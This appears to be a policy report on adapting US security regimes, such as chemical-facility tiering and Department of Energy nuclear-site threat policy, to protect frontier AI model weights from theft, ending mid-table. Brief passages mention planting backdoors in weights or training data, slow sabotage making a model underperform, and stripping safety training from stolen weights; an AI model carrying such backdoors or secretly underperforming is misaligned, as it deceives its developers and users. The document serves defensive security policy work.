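# US security regimes outside nuclear power as models for protecting AI developers

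## What a government-set security baseline is, and the regimes that could supply one

A government-set security baseline is the minimum protection that a state requires of an organisation holding something dangerous or secret. The United States has written several, including standards for biological laboratories that keep anthrax and for contractors that run nuclear weapons plants. A government agency decides how much security is enough, and the organisation that holds the asset, called the operator from here on, does the daily work of providing it.

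No comparable federal baseline covers AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, describes a handful of powerful developers writing their own standards with almost no oversight. It would extend to AI the US approach to nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, in which "the government defines the hazard". The analogy is loose, though. Existing regimes differ greatly in whom they cover and what kind of attacker they are designed to guard against, so it matters which parts of which regime a drafter copies.

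### Model weights and who gets hurt

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers in that function that training adjusts repeatedly, using enormous quantities of data, until the function gives good answers. The trained weights are stored in a file, which was several terabytes for a frontier model in 2024, and anyone who copies the file can run the model.

Running a model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) from a trained model. Both models are long out of date, but the difference in cost explains why weights attract thieves. Stealing the weights spares a thief the cost of training, which stealing the training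 data or the design does not. The thief then needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

*Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a controlled interface such as a chat product, from open-weight models, which anyone can download. As RAND points out, guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing, so a security baseline makes sense only for weights that a developer intends to keep closed or has not yet released.

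Theft of a model's weights would hurt the developer. It could also hurt people who have never dealt with the company, for example, if the model is good enough to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can monitor use only on its own servers, and whoever holds the weights can remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk.

Another worry is that an intruder could tamper with the weights, or the data used to train them, and might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the intruder can trigger later. Thiergart also described slower sabotage, in which a model gradually underperforms and nobody can tell why. RAND's 2024 report deliberately excludes tampering and covers only theft, copying and mimicry. A rule that adopted its measures unchanged would therefore protect against tampering only where those measures happen to prevent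 it too.

### Why a company may spend too little

Suppose, using invented figures, that a security measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a theft by one percentage point. A theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The measure is then worth $10 million to the company and $210 million to society as a whole, so a company that counts only its own losses will rationally turn it down.

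Economists call the $20 billion an externality. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives the backdoor as the clearest example. If a foreign government plants one for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not change. IFP's essay, written by researchers behind the RAND report, adds a second mechanism, which is intense competition between AI developers. A developer that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them.

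One developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written something close to this into its own rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, once committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and attributes the change to a "collective action problem." The strongest protections against the theft of model weights are among the recommendations for the industry.

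*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, sets out a reasonable case against government rules. The first argument is that developers already have valuable intellectual property to protect, many have the money and expertise to protect it, and several have published security frameworks. The second is that strict rules might shut out small firms or slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on. The first argument seems right, but it covers only losses that fall on the company, so it leaves out the $20 billion in the example. The second concerns the burden of the rules, which bears on how demanding a baseline should be and who pays for it.

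Mitch and colleagues compared US compliance regimes in fields including chemicals, electricity and health care, and found that the bodies responsible for them had generally acted because they thought market forces were not producing enough security. They could not establish which regimes work best, because operators' security performance is mostly not public. Any comparison of these regimes therefore relies on how they operate and on the failures that became known.

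### Naming the attacker

Calling a facility secure means little without specifying the attacker. An adversary baseline is a government's statement of the attacker that an operator must be able to withstand. The government can state it explicitly or imply it through a rule. For example, a regulation that requires only a locked door implies an intruder whom a locked door would stop.

The best-known explicit baseline is nuclear power's design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. They are well trained and willing to die, may arrive in several teams with automatic weapons and explosives, and may also use a vehicle bomb, a cyberattack or an insider's help. Non-public documents give the details. The operator designs its defences to that description, and the Commission tests them with mock attacks.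 However, a separate regulation exempts reactor operators from building in defences against attack by an enemy of the United States, including foreign governments. A similar exemption for AI developers would leave out foreign governments, the attackers who worry people most, so it is worth looking at how other regimes have handled the problem.

For model weights, the nearest thing to a shared vocabulary is RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. It began as a proposal in the 2024 report. RAND's researchers sorted attacks into five classes by the resources and skill behind them, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class. They interviewed 32 people, drawn from national security agencies, the security industry and AI developers, among others. Each level is the protection that it takes to stop the matching class of attack:

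- SL1 likely stops amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2 likely stops most opportunistic professionals, so long as they put only moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3 likely stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that a top country can mount more than 100 times a year.
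- SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The hedges are RAND's, and the last is noticeably weaker than the rest. For each level, RAND set a benchmark listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except where the company needs them to serve customers. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies.

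None of this has legal force. RAND described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less as the levels rose. At the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. "SL4" therefore identifies an attacker fairly well but is a much less reliable guide to which measures would stop that attacker. The scale also does not settle which level a developer ought to reach, a choice the government would make by setting an adversary baseline.

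### Where developers stand now

Public evidence on frontier developers' security levels is thin, but the estimates are similar. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 measures and some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

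According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact grade, but it barely weakens the broader point. Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 put state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. RAND and Anthropic might disagree about whether the company has fully reached SL3, but neither places it at SL4.

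Smaller attackers have had some success too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 unauthorised people used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, and a company may well guard its weights better than its other systems. Still, these incidents would be surprising at companies comfortably above SL3.

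That leaves them one level short of what Anthropic's policy recommends, which is industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for two kinds of model: those that could replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons, and those that could automate or greatly speed up AI research itself. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, on what improvement would take: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. All of these could slow a developer's work on new models and put it at a disadvantage to rivals that do not adopt them.

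### Six regimes to borrow from

Six US regimes outside nuclear power each provide part of a model for a government-set security baseline, and four of their terms need defining. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may be trusted with classified information, which the company cannot hold without one. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity at three levels. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a federal list of the most dangerous ones. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building accredited for the most restricted intelligence.

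| Regime | Asset protected | What brings an operator under the rules | Does it name an attacker? | Who checks | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial security and facility clearance | Classified information in contractors' hands | Work for the government that needs classified access | No single one; general duties against spying and insiders | For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Yes |
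| Chemical facility tiering (CFATS) | Chemicals that someone could steal, release or sabotage | Holding enough of a listed chemical to count as high-risk | Only terrorists, in general terms | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, while the rules applied | No; the legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Select agent rules | Listed pathogens and toxins | Possessing, using or transferring one | No; each operator assesses the threats to its own site | Health or agriculture inspectors; the FBI screens people | Yes |
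| CMMC | Federal contract information and controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret) | A defense contract that requires certification | In part; Level 3 aims at well-resourced, persistent hackers | The contractor, a private assessor or the Defense Department, depending on level | In part; its second phase is under suspension |
| Department of Energy weapons-site policy | Nuclear weapons, their parts and weapons-usable material | A contract to run a site that holds them | Yes, in a classified document | The Department, including an office independent of the site's managers | Yes |
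| SCIF standards | Sensitive compartmented information | A need to store, discuss or process it | No single one; measures vary with the threat at the location | An accrediting official from the responsible agency | Yes |

Four of the six regimes cover something that belongs to the government, or that the operator handles on its behalf, and the operator has agreed to the rules to get the work. Model weights, by contrast, belong to the company that trained them. Only the chemical and select agent rules were written to cover a private organisation simply because of what it has on its premises, and only the select agent rules are still in force.

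RAND's scale already uses standards from this list. The SL3 benchmark includes the Defense Department's most demanding level of CMMC, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the government uses for top secret compartmented information. A developer that followed the scale would therefore encounter at least two of these regimes even if Congress never acted.

### Two ways to write a rule

A performance standard states the required result and lets the operator choose the means. The chemical rules contained 18 of them, covering such things as deterring theft and controlling access. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals on an open campus. Requiring a fence would make little sense there, but under a standard that requires control over who gets to the chemicals, the university can concentrate on securing the doors of that building.

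A prescriptive standard specifies the security measures an organization must take. The industrial security rules are largely prescriptive. For example, they list the approved containers and storage areas for secret documents, and a contractor can't use its own alternative on the grounds that it is equally secure. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that this made the rules easier to understand and follow. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and a common complaint is that companies meet the listed requirements and assume they are safe.

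Performance standards have drawbacks too. Skilled reviewers must read each operator's security plan and judge whether it is good enough, which does not scale well. They also need to know what kind of attacker the plan should stop, since "control access" requires very different measures against an amateur than against a foreign intelligence service. With a prescriptive rule, inspectors don't have to decide this because the rule's writer already has, perhaps without noticing. The rule then stays the same even if attackers improve. Flexibly worded standards can also become outdated. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

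RAND placed its own benchmarks nearer the prescriptive end, arguing that organisations left to define their own needs can reach very different ideas of what robust security requires. A baseline for AI developers could combine fixed rules for basics such as login security with performance standards where the technology is still changing.

### What a drafter has to settle

Whoever writes a security baseline for AI developers has to make eight decisions. Their order matters because the choice of which attacker to defend against shapes most of the decisions after it.

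1. Coverage: which developers and which models come under the rules, and what measurable fact about them triggers the duty.
2. The adversary that a covered developer must withstand, and how much of that description to publish.
3. The company itself. Foreign owners or investors may have enough influence to reach the weights without breaking in.
4. People. Some of RAND's experts wanted authorised access to the weights cut to a few dozen employees at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Someone also has to judge whether each of those employees can be trusted.
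5. Rooms, which for an AI developer include data centers far larger than anything the intelligence agencies had in mind when they wrote their building standards.
6. Networks: what controls the developer's computer systems need, and which of those systems the rules cover at all.
7. Checking whether the defences would actually stop the chosen attacker. A complete set of paperwork does not show that.
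8. The division of duties, costs and penalties between company and state, for which Mitch and colleagues sketch arrangements running from binding federal standards to self-regulation. A company can lock its own doors and screen its own staff up to a point, but it cannot run a counterintelligence service.

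## Deciding which developers and models are covered: the chemical facility method

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) covered sites based on the chemicals they held, so a company could not avoid the rules by declining government work. The rules date from 2007 and are no longer in force, but they are still the fullest US example of tiering, or sorting operators into risk classes with different security duties.

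The regulator, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security, had to sort very different kinds of facilities. *CFATS Risk Tiering* (McClure and Easton, 2022), a briefing by two CISA officials, includes wineries, colleges and farm cooperatives alongside oil refineries. Whoever writes AI rules will have far fewer organisations to consider but a similar problem, because many of them train models and only some of those models would do much harm if stolen.

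### The list and the first report

The process started with a list of 322 "chemicals of interest". Each had a screening threshold quantity, the amount at which an operator had to report its holdings. This amount depended on what an attacker might do with the chemical. Some chemicals could escape as a toxic cloud or explode on site, while others could be stolen for use elsewhere. A few gave off poisonous gas if a saboteur added water.

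The thresholds varied widely as a result. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets a threshold of 100 grams for certain chemical weapons agents, and an operator had to add together everything it held from that group. Operators did not have to count propane in tanks of 10,000 pounds or less. In a mixture, a chemical listed because it could form a toxic cloud generally counted only if it made up at least 1% of the weight. Congress excluded some sites, such as public water systems and facilities that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already regulated.

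An operator that reached a threshold had 60 days to complete an online survey called a Top-Screen, and a company officer or the officer's delegate had to attest that the answers were accurate. If an operator did not file, CISA could presume that its site was high-risk, and could then fine the operator or order it to stop operating. Without this kind of presumption, the operators with the most to hide would be better off not filing.

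An operator whose site reached a threshold only had to report. CISA then scored the site to decide whether it was high-risk. It placed high-risk sites in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous, and released the rest from the program.

### How CISA scored a site

The score came from a short formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the relative likelihood that someone will attempt the attack. CISA based its estimates, which varied with the chemical and how the operator shipped it, on the judgments of intelligence agencies and other experts.

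Vulnerability is the relative likelihood that an attempted attack will succeed. This factor covered only inherent features of the site and its containers. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a 2019 fact sheet, cites underground storage and containers too large to carry off easily as examples. Hiring more guards would not have lowered the score, because guards were part of the security plan, which came later.

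Consequence is the severity of a successful attack, which CISA expressed as an estimated number of deaths. For a release at the site, CISA's analysts modelled how gas or a blast would spread and laid the result over a map of where people are by day and by night. For a theft, they modelled an attack elsewhere, such as the release of a toxic chemical in three full subway cars at rush hour.

The real scores and cut-offs are not public, so the values below are invented. Each factor runs from 0 to 10. A site that scores at least 700 is in Tier 1, at least 450 in Tier 2, at least 250 in Tier 3, and at least 100 in Tier 4. CISA releases any site that scores below 100.

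| Invented site | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic gas in surface tanks beside a town | 9 | 8 | 10 | 720 | Tier 1 |
| B: the same gas beside the same town, stored deep underground | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90 | Released |
| C: portable drums of an ingredient for explosives | 8 | 9 | 2 | 144 | Tier 4 |

An attack on site B could kill as many people as one on site A, and terrorists want to attack both equally. Site B still drops out because an attack there would almost certainly fail. If CISA had added the factors instead of multiplying them, A would have scored 27, B 20 and C 19, putting B above C and not very far behind A. Unlike adding, multiplying does not let a high factor make up for a low one. McClure and Easton therefore describe it as "AND" logic, meaning that a serious risk needs an attacker, a weakness and a large harm together.

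The actual scores did not follow that logic at first. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Security* (2023) cites a 2013 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that assessments up to then had been based mostly on consequence and had largely left out threat and vulnerability. Under that approach, A and B in the invented example would both have scored 10 and been placed in the same tier. The government would have asked B's owner for expensive protection against an attack that was unlikely to succeed, and C would have looked harmless by comparison.

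The Department reviewed the method in 2013 with a panel from industry, universities and government, and in 2016 introduced a revised version that used all three factors. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, verified it.

Multiplication has a weakness too, because one badly underestimated factor drags down the whole score. If B's underground store has an access tunnel that nobody considered and its true vulnerability is 6, the product is 540 and the site belongs in Tier 2. Threat is probably the hardest factor to estimate, since attacks on chemical plants are rare and there is little data. Attackers also adapt, which makes it difficult to measure threat and vulnerability separately, as the Congressional Research Service points out. A terrorist who learns that a site is easy to enter becomes more likely to choose it, so greater vulnerability raises the threat. A 2010 National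 Academies study recommended that the Department look for alternatives to the formula that consider the resilience of whole systems, rather than scoring one facility at a time as CFATS did.

Operators could not check the calculations behind their risk scores. The scoring software ran on a classified system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and staff carried the survey data to it on DVDs. This secrecy keeps terrorists from looking up which sites score worst, but it also means that a company has to accept a costly classification largely on trust. In June 2023, the leaders of a House committee wrote to CISA seeking more transparency.

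### From a tier to an approved plan

A site's first tier was preliminary. Its operator then had 90 days to submit a security vulnerability assessment. In it, the operator identified the site's critical assets, described possible attackers from outside and inside, and judged how well existing defences would work. CISA used the assessment to confirm or change the tier.

The operator also had 120 days from CISA's notice to submit a site security plan. The plan had to address each weakness found in the assessment and meet the program's 18 performance standards, which covered access, theft, cyber sabotage, staff training, reporting serious incidents and background checks on personnel, including for terrorist ties. The standards were the same for all four tiers, but the measures CISA would accept varied by tier.

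CISA approved plans in two steps. It first read the plan and, if it looked adequate, issued a letter of authorization. An inspector then visited, and CISA issued a letter of approval if the plan matched the site. A long backlog built up at this stage in the program's early years. CISA could reject a plan for failing a performance standard, but the regulation barred it from rejecting one because a particular measure was present or absent. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Process* describes a quicker route that operators in Tiers 3 and 4 could choose, in which the agency accepted a plan unless it was deficient on its face and inspected the site afterwards.

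A site's tier could also change. Operators in Tiers 1 and 2 filed a new Top-Screen about every two years, and those in Tiers 3 and 4 about every three. Any operator that materially changed its site had to file again within 60 days. Removing a chemical could lower a site's tier or end its coverage, so the rules gave companies a reason to reduce the amount of dangerous material they kept on site.

### What would a threshold quantity be for AI?

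A chemical threshold works because the operator can easily measure the quantity of a chemical, an inspector can measure it again, and 100 grams of a nerve agent will be as deadly in five years as it is today. A threshold for AI has to measure something about the model itself rather than the number of copies, because one stolen copy gives the thief the whole model. A developer that deletes nine of its ten copies gives thieves fewer places to look but does not make a theft less harmful.

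The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and more compute has generally meant a more capable model. Mitch and colleagues use it in one of their sketches of a possible AI regime. Developers would register their models and report their training compute, and a federal body would sort the developers into tiers.

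| Tier | Training compute, in operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Above 10^26 | A security plan meeting both prescriptive and performance standards, designed to withstand foreign states; regular audits; continuous reporting; penetration testing by the government |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10^23 to 10^26 | A security plan meeting baseline prescriptive standards; yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Below 10^23 | Registration; baseline prescriptive standards; self-certification |

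Under this scheme, hackers from the National Security Agency or CISA could do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Developers in every tier would also have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours. The scheme closely resembles the chemical rules, and even requires a vulnerability assessment and a security plan from developers in the upper two tiers. The big difference is that a developer's tier depends only on compute, not on scores for threat, vulnerability or consequence.

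A developer whose largest model took 5×10^25 operations to train, half the Tier 1 threshold, would fall in Tier 2. It would have to meet the baseline, which Mitch and colleagues suggest could roughly match RAND's SL3. It would have no duty to withstand attacks by foreign states, and government hackers would not test its defences. The same tier could include a developer whose largest model took 10^23 operations, one five-hundredth as much.

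Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, as Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A 10^26 line would therefore class some of the most capable models of 2026 as medium-risk.

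Anthropic might still fall into Tier 1. The tiers sort developers, so a single model above the threshold would bring the whole company under the stricter duties. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov observed that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26. The concern is a developer that reaches the frontier using only models below the threshold. These rules would also give it a financial reason to stay below.

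Mitch and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and would let a five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, set the real ones. The board could lower the compute threshold quickly, but it would have to keep doing so as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year (an invented rate). A model that takes 10^26 operations this year would take 5×10^25 next year and 2.5×10^25 the year after. It would be equally dangerous each year, so the board would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same hazard, a problem chemical regulators never had with nerve agents.

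The rule would also have to define which operations count. Developers train a model first on large amounts of text (pretraining) and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. According to backslashN, Anthropic staff clarified that the company's figure includes the second stage. A legal threshold should include it too, since a good part of a model's ability can come from that stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly identical on the standard measure of pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

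### The objection to a lower line

Legislators are already arguing about a lower threshold. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, a threshold the developer in the example exceeds by a factor of five. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks says the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, which he estimates at roughly 10^27, and warns that the costs would favour the best-funded developers.

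The factor of 100 looks too large for much of the frontier. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, they exceeded 10^25 by less than a factor of ten. Sacks's "eventually" is better supported, because as computing gets cheaper, more firms will cross any fixed line, and many will be training models that are unremarkable by then. A fixed compute threshold thus tends to miss efficient models that are dangerous and cover larger ones that are not.

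How much the second error matters depends on what a developer must do after crossing the threshold. If it must take on the full set of duties, Sacks's objection is strong. Under CFATS, an operator that crossed a threshold only had to complete a survey at first, and it might hear within a few months that it had nothing more to do. The thresholds could therefore be low, 100 grams in one case.

### Triggers other than compute

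The most direct alternative is to measure what the model can do. Some developers already publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, and they test their models for these capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model improves their success. Anthropic's policy ties its SL4 recommendation to capabilities of this kind.

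A capability trigger would cover a sufficiently capable model even if training it took only 5×10^25 operations, which is its great advantage over a compute trigger. Its main problem is that nobody can test a model before it exists, and a thief can copy the weights during training or in the weeks of testing. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer testing its own model has a reason to hold back if a high score brings expensive duties. Chemical companies had the same incentive to under-report, but inspectors could check their reports by weighing the drums.

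An intermediate option is to measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining, known as its pretraining loss (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using this measure to set common limits on the pace of AI development, and a security rule could use it too. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for limits, and the objection about reinforcement learning seems decisive for a security threshold. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on pretraining, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A threshold on loss could therefore have put the weaker model under stricter protection. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different data, so a regulator would have to impose a common test before comparing their figures.

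A named list is much simpler. The government already has one for dangerous pathogens, and an organisation can tell whether the rules apply by checking the list for the pathogens it holds. A list suits pathogens because new ones are rare and the old ones keep their names. Developers release new models every few months, so a list of models would always be out of date, and the weights most worth stealing may belong to a model that the developer has not announced. A list of companies would need fewer updates because there are so few frontier developers, but it would miss a new developer until someone added it.

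Under CFATS, CISA could declare a facility high-risk at any time, based on any information available to it. With a similar power, an AI regulator could designate a newcomer, or a small model that turned out to be surprisingly good at designing pathogens, without waiting for a threshold to change. Developers would need some protection against careless designation. A chemical company that had materially changed its operations could ask CISA to reconsider, and CISA had to answer within 45 days.

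The remaining option is to cover developers through government contracts, as most of the other security regimes do. In another sketch by Mitch and colleagues, federal agencies would buy AI only from developers with an authorization, and the required security would rise with the sensitivity of the data involved. The White House could set this up through procurement policy, without a new law. However, developers could decline to participate, and a company with plenty of private customers might do so if the standards were expensive to meet. This puts pressure on the government to keep the standards modest.

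A contract trigger also ties protection to how the government uses a model rather than to the harm its weights could do. A model that sorts personnel files for an agency would need only basic security under this scheme, even if the same weights could help someone build a weapon. Mitch and colleagues note that agencies already use frontier models through approved cloud services, which lets developers supply the government without applying the full set of controls to their own development systems. A contract rule would have to explicitly cover those systems, where the weights are most exposed.

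### Using compute only to start the process

The chemical rules suggest that compute is better used to trigger a report than to set the tier. The threshold could be fairly low, perhaps 10^25 operations, and crossing it would require nothing beyond the report. Before training began, the developer would report the planned compute, the computers it intended to use and the results of tests on its previous models. CFATS offers a precedent for collecting information this early. Its definition of a chemical facility included sites that only planned to hold a dangerous quantity, and companies could submit a hypothetical Top-Screen to learn how a new building would affect their tier.

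The government would then assign a preliminary tier, as CISA did, and confirm or change it once capability tests were possible. The preliminary tier is hard to choose for the model at 5×10^25. A tier that is too low would leave the weights poorly protected in the months before anyone knows how dangerous they are, while one that is too high would make the developer build defences it may not need. A reasonable rule would be to start a developer in the top tier if its last model ended up there, because the next one will probably be more capable.

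The risk formula would transfer less well. Threat differs from one chemical plant to another, but the same few foreign intelligence services are interested in all the leading AI developers, so threat would hardly vary among them. Vulnerability in the CFATS sense would not vary much either, since model weights have no equivalent of underground chemical storage. Developers would therefore differ mostly in consequence. Scoring mostly by consequence was a fault in the chemical program because the neglected factors differed a great deal from site to site, but it may be close to correct for AI.

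CISA could calculate the consequence factor with physics, because its analysts knew how chlorine spreads and how many people lived downwind. An AI regulator would have to rely on capability tests and expert judgment about what a thief might do with a stolen model, so its scores would be rougher and developers would have more grounds to dispute them. A regulator could allow for this by using few tiers and placing doubtful cases in the higher tier until better tests are available. A startup that used more than 10^25 operations to train an ordinary model would file a report, show its test results and, in most cases, be told that it was not covered.

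## Writing down the attacker: the Department of Energy's policy for weapons sites

Once a regulator has decided which AI developers to cover, it has to specify what kind of attacker they must withstand. The Department of Energy (DOE) has rewritten its own description of the attacker several times since 2001, for the sites that hold nuclear weapons and the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them. DOE owns these sites, and contractors run them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency within DOE, is responsible for the weapons work.

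DOE uses a design basis threat, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors, but the document is classified. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose auditors read the classified versions. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004), the threat includes spies, criminals, violent activists and disgruntled employees, but terrorists generally pose the most demanding threat. The 2003 version described terrorists who were well armed, knew small-unit tactics, were willing to die and could attack without warning. The number of attackers is secret. DOE routinely assumes that an insider is helping them, and a companion list gives their possible weapons and tactics.

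### Grading the material

Protection at these sites rises with the material's value to an attacker. DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (Order 470.7, approved August 5, 2026) contains the current grading table. The table rates each form of material from A to E for attractiveness, which broadly reflects how easily a thief could make a weapon from it. Attractiveness and quantity together determine the material's category, from I (the most dangerous) to IV.

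| Attractiveness | Examples | Plutonium needed for Category I | Uranium-235 needed for Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assembled weapons and test devices | Any amount | Any amount |
| B | Weapon cores; metal ready for recasting | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| C | Oxides, nitrates and other high-grade materials | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| D | Residues that need extensive reprocessing | Never Category I; Category II from 16 kg | Never Category I; Category II from 50 kg |
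| E | Highly irradiated or very dilute material | Always Category IV | Always Category IV |

Three kilograms of plutonium are therefore in Category I as metal but in Category II as oxide. GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007) explains that smaller quantities cannot produce a nuclear explosion by themselves, but a thief could scatter them as a radioactive poison or collect enough for a weapon.

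DOE calls this kind of collecting "roll-up". Suppose one building holds 1.5 kg of plutonium metal and another holds 3 kg of plutonium in oxide. Each is in Category II. For these calculations, DOE counts a kilogram of plutonium in oxide as a third of a kilogram, so together the buildings hold the equivalent of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 kg, which is over the 2 kg line for Category I. The site has to take this into account only if the assumed attackers could get to both buildings, bring the material together and complete the attack. The material's category therefore depends partly on how the attacker is described.

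Quantity has no equivalent for model weights, but attractiveness does. An encrypted copy is useless to a thief without the key, much as highly irradiated material is of little use to a bomb-maker. Roll-up also applies, since an encrypted file on one server and its key on another are each fairly harmless alone, but an attacker who can reach both has the model.

### Denial, containment and recapture

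DOE also specifies how far an attack may get before the guards stop it. GAO describes three protection strategies:

- **Denial of access.** The guards must stop the attackers before they touch the material. DOE may require this where attackers could assemble and detonate an improvised nuclear device on the spot.
- **Denial of task.** The attackers may reach the target, but the guards must stop them before they complete a specific task, such as stealing a weapon.
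- **Containment with recapture.** The attackers may get hold of the material, but they must not leave the site with it, and the guards must recover it as soon as possible.

In October 2001 the Secretary of Energy ordered every site to plan for denial, which some sites took to mean denial of access and others denial of task. Sites without a denial strategy estimated that full compliance would cost from about $30 million to $200 million each. They had not finished carrying out the order when the 2003 design basis threat replaced it with explicit definitions and rules about when each strategy applied.

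For model weights, denial of access means that an intruder never reads the file. Denial of task means that the intruder may read part of the file but cannot finish copying it. Containment with recapture would allow an intruder to make a full copy on another of the developer's machines, as long as the developer found and erased it before it left the network. Once a copy has left the network, recapture is hopeless, because the thief can make as many more as they like. Recovering a stolen hard drive a week later would therefore probably achieve nothing, unlike recovering stolen plutonium.

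Both weaker strategies depend on time. If the weights take up 4 terabytes, or 32 trillion bits, an intruder can send them out in about 53 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 100 million bits a second, the same theft takes about 89 hours, which gives security staff a reasonable chance of noticing.

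Slow connections don't protect against tampering, because an intruder can plant a backdoor without taking anything away. An intruder who sets off an improvised nuclear device on site doesn't need to remove anything either, so both threats call for denying access.

### Six versions in 23 years

On September 11, 2001, DOE's sites were basing their security on a 1999 threat description that officials soon recognised as obsolete. Replacing it took almost two years. The intelligence agencies were nine months late with the Postulated Threat, the estimate DOE traditionally starts from, and DOE sent drafts of the new description to its offices and contractors for comment. Meanwhile, the sites added guards, vehicle inspections and badge checks, at a cost of $18,000 to nearly $200,000 per site per week. Most sites did not run the computer models or full mock attacks that would have shown whether these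 measures worked.

| Date | Document | Main change |
|---|---|---|
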